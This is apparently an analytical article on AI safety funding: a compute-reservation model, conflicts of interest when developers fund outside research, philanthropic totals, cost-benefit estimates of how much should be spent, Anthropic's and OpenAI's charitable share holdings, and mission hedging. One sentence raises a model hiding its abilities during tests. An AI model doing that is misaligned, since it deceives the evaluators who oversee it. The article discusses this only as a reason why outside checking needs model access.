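In Gan's scenario, a developer starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months, and over 18 months AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe without reducing service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

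If ten percentage points of compute move from customers to safety research, customers lose 22 percent of theirs, but capability progress doesn't slow. If the ten points come from capability research instead, that research slows by only about 11 percent, because Gan assumes its speed depends on the square root of its compute. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. But it also lengthens the time spent at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will become available when capability research ends.

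In Gan's baseline, taking more compute from customers sacrifices less for the same reduction in risk if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute once capability research finishes. If they would receive a smaller share, capability research should give up some compute too. Customers would receive 95 percent if they could immediately use all the compute released when the research finishes, so the compute should come from them. If they could use none of it, they would stay at 45 percent and lose little from a delay.

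If customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures come from a rule that does more of the safety research early, when the knowledge can protect against more of what follows. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research improves on these results by less than one percentage point.

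The conclusion changes easily. Gan finds from one developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Capability research becomes the cheaper source when research's share exceeds 64 percent, even if customers could use everything it releases. Asking customers to give up much more has the same effect, because each further cut hurts them more. All the probabilities are scenario assumptions or follow from them, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts.

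Gan's model has one developer, so rivals appear only as a limit on how long that developer can delay. In practice, a country that imposed a reserved share alone would bear the cost at home and send much of the benefit abroad, as it would with a tax. Enforcement would also be difficult. An inspector might be able to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but would have more trouble distinguishing safety research from capability research. A reserved share would also give developers another reason for safety-washing.

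### Research on the payer's own products

A developer that pays for outside safety research is often paying people to look for faults in what it sells. OpenAI addressed this when it gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (the £5.6 million mentioned above), stating in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and paid for more of the projects that had already passed review. This is believable because applications had closed in September 2025, five months before the announcement. Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer the grant. At the average award size, OpenAI's money covered about 12 of the 60 awards.

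Later rounds do not have the same protection, because future applicants know who the backers are, and an institute that hopes for another gift has some reason to avoid embarrassing the donor. The AI Security Institute also relies on developers for early access to their models, which probably gives the developers more leverage than contributing a fifth of one grant fund does.

Some of the project's advisers also have ties to AI companies or award recipients. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also a member, and LawZero, which he founded, received an award, although the institute says reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, where excluding everyone who has them would exclude much of the expertise.

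Developers can influence which questions researchers study without choosing which projects get funded. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and that outsiders add most through theory and unusual approaches. This division of labour is sensible for making discoveries but works less well for checking developers' claims. Some of the most important claims, such as that a new model does not hide its abilities during tests, can only be checked with access to that model.

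A donor who can stop giving has some influence even without threatening to stop. Taxes and compulsory premiums would reduce this influence, because a developer could not withdraw the money after an unwelcome result. An insurer would also have a reason to want honest research, since it would pay the claims if the research made a dangerous model look safe.

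## How much is spent on safety, and how much economists say should be

Nobody publishes the total that donors, governments and developers spend on AI safety. Philanthropic spending is the easiest part to count because many funders list their grants or announce their budgets. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, collects these figures and gives best guesses where they are missing.

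### What the main funders give

The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its budget for catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | 60 | 200 | A goal in hiring material that Longview has since removed |
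| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | The most it says it will give this year |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 | A goal in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Manifund's estimate |
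| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total, so its entries matter most. Its $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public grant lists, $324 million for AI and $85 million for catastrophic risks more broadly. The broader list may include grants that have little to do with AI, but the AI list is incomplete. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing people into the field, which is more than the whole AI list. For 2026, the two lists had reached $287 million by 1 November. They omit $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians. With those grants the total is about $527 million, so almost half of the expected billion was still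 only planned.

The OpenAI Foundation's entry is weaker. In June the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Five months later it had not published a list of the grants. The Longview entry has changed a lot since an earlier version of the table, which reached $350 million by doubling six months of growth in a running total on Longview's website. Another Manifund database lists the Tactical Opportunities Fund at $25 million for 2026, not $40 million. Forecasts can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and the recommended grants came to $63 million.

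Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, or when the Tactical Opportunities Fund pays grantees through Manifund. The effect on the total is small, since leaving out Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund would lower the 2026 figure by less than 4 percent.

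*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives a much smaller figure for global spending on AI safety, just over $100 million in 2024. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) If the two figures measured the same thing, spending would have grown more than fivefold in a year. An estimate from Coefficient Giving is a reason to doubt that. It says philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as on AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. The low figure probably counts mainly technical research paid for by a few well-known funders, while the higher ones include policy work, computer security, training and conferences. None of them includes everything that developers spend on their own safety teams, or the budgets of government institutes.

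### Four hundred dollars to one

Investment in AI development is far larger. The consultancy McKinsey expects about $769 billion to go into AI infrastructure and models in 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026). McKinsey doubled the $384 billion it counted in the first half of the year. Dividing by the funders' total gives

$769 billion / $1.852 billion ≈ 415,

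or $415 of investment for each dollar of safety philanthropy. With McKinsey's figure of $145 billion for 2025, the ratio that year was 256. Safety giving more than tripled between the two years, but investment grew fivefold.

The ratio compares different kinds of spending. Most of the $769 billion buys chips, buildings and power equipment that will serve customers for years, and safety researchers can use some of the same machines. If chip prices halved, the ratio would fall sharply, but nobody would be safer. The ratio also leaves out safety work inside the companies. If developers and their suppliers devoted 1 percent of the $769 billion to safety, that would be $7.7 billion, about four times all the philanthropy, and the ratio would drop from 415 to 81. Another measure is the share of published research. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that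 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, or roughly 30 to 100 other papers for each safety paper.

The comparison shows how much more money investors can raise when they expect a return, but not how much should be spent on safety. A town may spend a hundred times as much on a bridge as on inspecting it and still have enough inspectors.

### Putting a price on the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate the right amount with a method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. The agencies value an average American's life at around $10 million, a figure based on how people trade money against small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

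At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to reduce their economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP. He claims only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, not that this was the right amount.

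His model has a typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. A catastrophe that kills everyone may happen once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*,

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of the life that remains after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future slightly. It is worth spending more until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the lower risk helps. Jones rearranges this condition into

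*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. If remaining life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. Jones thinks a risk of 1 percent and an η of at least 0.01 are reasonable, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent.

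The full model needs an explicit link between money and risk. Jones assumes

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how fast money removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The table gives the best annual spending for ten years, unless the row specifies another period.

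| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
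| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows these inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With initial risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

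Jones calls the baseline selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on reducing catastrophic risks. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on the welfare of the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

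A selfish individual would still free-ride, though. The model assumes that everybody pays, so its result is an argument for taxes. Jones told Gilson (2026), of Stanford's business school, that one possibility is to fund safety research with a tax on the chips used for AI.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That reduction is worth 0.0025 × $10 million = $25,000 per person, less than a third of its cost, yet the model's optimal spending is almost 1.6 years' GDP over the decade. Returns diminish as spending rises, but even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

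The cause appears to be an inconsistent time period. The March 2025 version of the paper counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but it seems to count only one year of lost consumption when it compares the sacrifice with the value of life. Solving the equation this way reproduces the published shares for 5, 10 and 20 years.

If the model includes the cost of all ten years, spending 15.8 percent of GDP is best when the initial risk is 10 percent, rather than 1 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP, and below about 2.4 percent, it is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are probably too high as well.

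Current spending is still far below these estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Under those numbers and his assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk, the best share of GDP to spend is 8 to 16 percent. The simpler formula's 1.8 percent becomes a total spread over ten years, or 0.18 percent a year. In a $31 trillion economy, that is about $56 billion a year, thirty times what the philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026.

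### Three thousand times too little?

A post by Impatient_Longtermist concluded from Jones's paper that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. If the world spent $100 million that year, that comes to $300 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The post describes this as 1 to 8 percent of American GDP, but $1.5 trillion is roughly 5 percent, and 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion.

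The lower end of the range matches Jones's minimum of 1 percent, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion. The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on which figure is used for current spending.

| Current spending | Increase needed to reach $310 billion | Increase needed to reach $56 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the low count for 2024) | 3,100 times | 560 times |
| $450–750 million (implied by Coefficient Giving's climate comparison) | 410–690 times | 75–125 times |
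| $1.85 billion (funders' total expected for 2026) | 170 times | 30 times |

A later extension of Jones's model adds some altruism and infers how much from the foreign aid governments already give. In this version, people divide their income among their own consumption, foreign aid and AI safety. Their spending on aid that saves lives shows how much consumption they will give up for a stranger. Safety research lowers the risk for some 8 billion strangers at once, so people who value those strangers as they value aid recipients should pay for it on their behalf too. This raises the best amount of safety spending from 1.8 to 4 percent of GDP. Because the extension starts from Jones's 1.8 percent, it is also unclear whether its 4 percent is a yearly amount or a total for the decade.

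Governments also give aid to win allies or help their exporters. The extension therefore uses only the part of aid meant to save lives, though mixed motives could affect that part too. It describes the field as underfunded by three orders of magnitude, but its own figures imply a gap of 50 to 100 times, since they put American spending at $1 billion to $2 billion a year and the minimum it should reach at about $100 billion.

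### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

All of these results depend on how much a dollar lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that. Jones chose his range for this effect as an illustration. A more useful question is how much a billion dollars would have to lower the risk to be worth spending.

| Standard | Reduction in the risk of extinction that justifies $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 340 million Americans, each life valued at $10 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
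| 8 billion people, at the $5,000 it costs a highly effective health charity to save a life | 1 in 40,000 |

In Jones's baseline, the first billion dollars lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million, which fails both tests. This estimate may be far too pessimistic about early spending, because Jones assumes that the first dollar does only slightly more good than the billionth, whereas a young field might make unusually cheap discoveries. It could also be too optimistic if nobody yet knows what kind of research would help.

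The second row comes from a commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post, who objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing governments, which routinely use the higher value when they decide how to protect their own citizens. The $10 million is the most that a government should pay to save a life, while the $5,000 is what it costs to save one in a poor country. A donor who would otherwise give to a health charity needs to use the $5,000 figure, unless they also value the future generations that extinction would prevent.

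Growiec and Prettner compare a future with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain but people give up part of their consumption every year, forever. This avoids having to estimate how much each dollar of spending reduces the risk. Even with a risk of about 1 percent, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 percent of consumption for certainty. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But their calculation gives the most that certainty would be worth, and no one can buy certainty. If $1 trillion of research would remove only a hundredth of the risk, it could be a bad purchase even if removing all of the risk were worth far more than $1 trillion.

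### If the danger is exaggerated

The 1 percent in Growiec and Prettner's calculation represents the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist who thinks the danger is small, and they place it at the bottom of the range among AI experts. People who think extinction is much less likely than that can accept Jones's whole method and still reject his conclusion. Even in the published version, a risk of 0.1 percent makes the best amount to spend zero if his other baseline assumptions stay the same.

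Critics can also question the survey because its respondents, who had published in leading AI outlets, know how to build AI systems but have no record of forecasting human extinction, and no such record could exist. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and similar papers assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. If such a system often gained more by cooperating, the probability of disaster would be lower than the probability of building one with the wrong goals.

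The usual reply is that spending should depend on the average over the possibilities, so being fairly confident that the danger is small isn't enough to rule out spending. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that the risk is 0.1 percent but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is 20 percent. Their average is about 4 percent, and at that level the model still recommends some spending, even with all ten years of cost counted. But nearly all of the average comes from a possibility that may be little more than a guess, as it did in the early case for donating to the Singularity Institute.

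When the risk is uncertain, a government could also wait, paying now for better evidence about the danger and spending more on safety later if that evidence is worrying. This works only if the evidence arrives early enough for the extra money to help.

### Whether the field can use more money

If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would pay for 3,700 people. Jones's 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion, would pay for 620,000, more than any university system could train within a few years. A government with that budget would have to spend most of it on other things, such as secure data centres and defences against engineered diseases. It might also give up some economic output by accepting slower progress in AI, just as most of the 4 percent of GDP lost to Covid-19 was activity that people gave up.

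Even without a limit on staff, the next dollar would probably do less good than the average one. Raising spending from $1.85 billion to $310 billion takes a little over seven doublings. If every doubling reduced risk by the same amount, the whole increase would achieve about seven times as much as the first doubling, at 167 times the cost. The economic models may be right about the total, but they are little help in judging whether a particular organisation needs another million dollars.

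People who review applications have better evidence on that narrower question. In 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, many of them growing quickly. Lightcone Commons now expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, well above its original forecast. This suggests that reviewers can find ways to spend more, but it doesn't show that the extra grants are as good as the earlier ones. Rejections are also hard to interpret. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small programme for research on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, which could mean that it lacked money or that most applications were weak.

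By September 2026, billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. It made an exception for political candidates and some partisan groups, which can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and depend on small donors. Organisations that limit how much of their budget may come from one source have a similar gap. Coefficient Giving notes that if a group will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures, a dollar from another donor can let it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. A field can therefore have plenty of money that some of its organisations cannot use.

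Funders are also trying to create more safety organisations. In September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new ones between $200,000 and over $200 million, depending on their stage. The new mathematicians' institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 people by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. Such offers suggest that good founders and managers are now scarcer than money, at least for technical research. Grantmakers are scarce as well. Manifund counts about 140 full-time staff at the funders in its table, which works out at $13 million per person for 2026. At that rate, grantmakers will find it hard to investigate new groups as carefully as the old ones.

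More money could do harm in politics. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that only a few advocacy groups in Washington could use a large influx of money, and that most of them think alike about tactics. If donors give heavily to those few, he expects opponents to organise and politicians to become suspicious. High-profile spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. Leicht wants donors to build up groups across the political spectrum before the money arrives, because the existing groups have a strong incentive to protect their position.

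## Fortunes made in AI as a source of safety money

The money Leicht expects to reach Washington belongs to people who work at AI companies. It could eventually exceed everything donors have given to AI safety so far, but most of it is in shares that the owners have promised to give away without naming a cause. Totals in press reports often add together shares already set aside for giving, promises the giver can withdraw, and forecasts of what rich people will decide to do.

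### Anthropic's shares

On 20 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO). The sale raised $93.5 billion, more than any earlier IPO, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. None of that sum is charitable money, but the listing matters to charities because donors will be able to sell, at a public price, shares that few people could buy before.

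CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. They closed at $126.00 on 4 December, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

The table shows the value of the promises by Anthropic and its staff at three of these prices. The share counts for the fund and the match come from UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The counts for the employees and the founders are calculated from dollar estimates, the first by TechCrunch and the second in an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

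| Promise | Shares | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $63 billion | $71 billion | $107 billion |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | 1,350 million | $100 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $18 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | 550 million | $41 billion | $46 billion | $69 billion |

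Together these make up about 18 percent of the company, close to the roughly 20 percent reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion excludes the founders' pledge and is based on a price of around $95 a share for the other three.

Anthropic committed shares to the fund in October, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), they amount to 5 percent of the company, and the board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the IPO price, the shares reached the first 50 percent rise at $124.50, a price they passed on 4 December. A 2 percent addition would then be worth about $43 billion.

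Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it still controls the shares. It chose a limited liability company over a registered charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving, and it has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It has promised to explain later how it will govern the fund. Until then, nobody outside the company can say who would decide between, for instance, funding a safety laboratory and giving cash to unemployed workers.

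The seven founders can withdraw their pledge, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS points out. Its value has followed Anthropic's share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion early in 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Later that year Spear's, a magazine about private wealth, estimated it at $86.8 billion. By 4 December it was worth about $170 billion, although the founders had not promised anything more.

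Roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation match, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share a newer employee donates. An early employee who donates $1 million of stock therefore sends $4 million to charities they choose. An employee who breaks a pledge presumably loses the match, which makes these pledges somewhat more dependable than the founders'.

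Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, in The Straits Times, reports that certain insiders could sell some of their shares from the first day of trading, and that more shares will be released after earnings announcements. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock the day after the debut.

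Even a completed donation may take years to reach a safety group. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that Anthropic employees could hold up to $60 billion in donor-advised funds after the listing. A donor gets the tax deduction when money enters such an account, but a charity receives nothing until the donor recommends a grant.

### The OpenAI Foundation

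The OpenAI Foundation already holds about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, a stake worth more than $200 billion at the company's April 2026 valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but does not plan to go public before 2027, so these shares are harder to sell than Anthropic's.

In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience, with no spending timetable. The $130 million of resilience grants it was finalising in June were about half a percent of that commitment, and model safety is only one part of the programme. The foundation has also hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving, which may improve its health grants but does not increase the share that goes to safety.

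The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, the company whose shares make up its wealth. If one of its grants led to rules that held OpenAI back, the foundation would have less to give away. A charity with a diversified endowment would not face this conflict.

### How much is meant for safety

The least certain figures are forecasts of future giving. Ransohoff argued in May 2026 that the AI boom would add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what rich Americans intend to give. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion a year, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. *The Economist*, cited by Spear's, estimated that the two listings could unlock $430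 billion in total. All of these figures cover every charitable cause, not just AI safety.

| Money | How firm it is | Amount reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, up to $160 million | Committed | All of it |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Shares committed, under Anthropic's control | No announced amount |
| Founders' pledge | Voluntary and revocable | No announced amount |
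| Employees' pledges and the match | Pledged, with shares reserved for the match | Whatever each employee chooses |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares owned, $25 billion committed | Part of the resilience programme |
| $37 billion to $100 billion a year | Forecast | None |

The grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests, is Coefficient Giving's largest for technical safety work, according to Observer. It is far smaller than the other entries, but it is the only one a safety laboratory could include in its budget.

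Anthropic says its fund concentrates on areas other than safety and interpretability research because the company does that work itself, since it has commercial value as well as public benefits. For the fund, it suggests large gifts to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, and it discusses at some length workers who lose out from AI. The reasoning about commercial value applies only to safety research that a developer can sell, and donations would add most to research with no commercial value.

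In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the career adviser 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. It adds that safety could receive that much every year if Ransohoff is right. That would require donors to give safety about 14 percent of her lower figure or 5 percent of her higher one. If they gave 2 percent of the lower figure, safety would get $740 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend on it in 2026.

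Other causes are competing for the same donors. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow and has secured investment to supply many more recipients with phones. Animal-welfare groups also expect new support. Ben Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant, praised the founders' pledge but told Spear's he had seen no hard evidence of billions being committed to big problems.

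### Giving before the wave arrives

Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that the expected wave of donations favours giving now rather than later. If the charities a donor cares about will receive much more money next year, the donor's dollars do more good this year, while those charities are still short of funds. He said he would probably follow this reasoning in his own giving.

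The size of the effect depends on how quickly extra money does less good as funding grows. Suppose the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total budget. If annual giving triples from $1.85 billion to $5.55 billion, the next dollar does a third as much good. A donor who waits until then would need their investments to triple to do as much good as they could by giving now.

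This comparison assumes that the need for safety research stays constant. If next year's AI systems are far more dangerous, or if researchers by then know much better what to do, a dollar given later could do more good even if the field has more money. Many Anthropic employees also seem to think their shares are underpriced. Transformer reports that prospective buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell, and someone who expects the price to triple has little reason to sell soon.

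Kaufman's argument also requires the charity to spend the gift before the expected wave of donations arrives. A group that adds the gift to its reserves has only moved the donor's savings into its own account. The argument is therefore strongest for groups that must turn down good staff or projects today, and for work that helps the field use later money well, such as training grantmakers. It is weaker for a group that would hire people it could afford only if the later donations came. Some FTX Future Fund grantees ran into trouble this way when promised money they had planned around was not paid.

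Most of the people with the largest fortunes can't act on this advice, because the restrictions on their shares last until about the time the wave is expected. The advice is more useful to donors of moderate means whose money is already in cash.

### Matching investments to the need

For a donor who decides to wait, the best investment depends on both its expected return and the situations in which it gains value. Mission hedging means holding assets that do well when the donor's cause most needs money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran worked out the theory in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), a paper on how foundations should invest in companies whose activities they oppose. If a company's profits rise with the harm that a foundation is trying to offset, holding more of its shares, rather than divesting, gives the foundation more money when there is more harm to offset.

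Suppose that AI progress turns out either fast or slow, with equal probability. AI shares return 2.5 times the original investment in the fast future and 0.5 times in the slow one, while an index fund returns 1.5 times in both. The two investments have the same average return. If a safety dollar does 3 units of good in the fast future and 1 in the slow one, a dollar held in AI shares does

(2.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / 2 = 4.0

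units of good on average, compared with 3.0 for the index fund. If the values are reversed, so that a safety dollar is worth 1 in the fast future and 3 in the slow one, AI shares yield only 2.0.

| Investment | Return if AI is fast | Return if AI is slow | Good done if a dollar is worth 3 when fast, 1 when slow | Good done if a dollar is worth 1 when fast, 3 when slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
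| Index fund | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In general, if *R* is the return and *v* is the good that a dollar does when the donor spends it,

average of *R* × *v* = (average *R*) × (average *v*) + covariance of *R* and *v*.

The covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together. The averages contribute 1.5 × 2 = 3 in every case. For AI shares, the covariance is +1 with the first set of values and −1 with the second, and for the index fund it is zero.

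A hedger can accept a lower average return. With the first set of values, AI shares would do as much good as the index fund even if they returned only 1.83 in the fast future, which would lower their average return from 1.5 to about 1.17. A donor who believes the first set of values should give now only if a dollar given today does more than 4 units of good, while one who believes the second set should give now if it does more than 3.

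Which set is closer to the truth is a matter of judgment. Fast progress leaves less time to solve safety problems, which makes extra work more urgent. But it also leaves less time to hire and train people, so money that arrives during it may come too late. If slow progress gives researchers ten more years to use a grant, a dollar could be worth more than it would be under fast progress.

The value of a dollar also depends on what other funders own. Suppose the good done by the next dollar equals the need divided by the field's total money, and the need is 3 in the fast future and 1 in the slow one. Together, the other funders start with one unit of money. A small donor, whose gift barely changes the total, then faces the following choice.

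| What the other funders hold | Value of the next dollar if AI is fast | If AI is slow | Small donor's result with AI shares | With an index fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds only | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 75% AI shares, 25% index funds | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| AI shares only | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The need is three times as great in the fast future in every row, but in the last row the small donor does better with the index fund. This is because the other funders' wealth depends so heavily on AI's success that the field runs short of money in the slow future. On these assumptions, the field should keep three quarters of its money in AI shares. An additional donor should buy AI shares as a hedge if the field holds less than that, and own something else if it holds more.

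Too little is public about real funders' holdings to place the field in this table with confidence. But an Anthropic employee deciding what to do with restricted stock should probably assume that plenty of future safety money already depends on the value of AI companies. The employee's salary and career prospects depend on the industry too. Selling some shares and holding the proceeds outside AI could therefore do more for AI safety, even for someone who fully accepts the theory of mission hedging.

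### When most funders own AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all of its wealth in one AI company, and Anthropic's donors have much of theirs in another. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first round. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but if the nonprofit spends the proceeds on charity, its budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Good Ventures also held about $10 billion in assets, according to Observer. That money comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, which gives the field some protection if AI companies lose value.

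A nonprofit with many funders can usually survive the loss of one. Suppose it has five equal funders, each with a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withdraw together is 1 in 100,000. If all five are rich because of the same shares and withdraw together when the price collapses, the chance is 1 in 10. The nonprofit's average loss is the same in both cases, but it has a serious chance of closing only in the second.

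The Public Benefit Fund's 850 million shares lost $32 billion in value in the first week of trading, as the price fell from $111.50 at opening to a low of $73.85 six days later. That loss was about 17 times what all safety philanthropists expect to give in 2026. By 4 December the shares had regained more than they had lost. A fund that spends a fixed percentage of its current value each year would pass such swings on to its grantees, whereas one with a fixed dollar budget would have to sell more shares after a fall.

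AI companies' share prices don't always move together. On 4 December a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets sent Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft down, while Anthropic closed at a record high. Owning shares in several AI companies gives some protection against trouble at one of them, but much less against a general loss of faith in AI.

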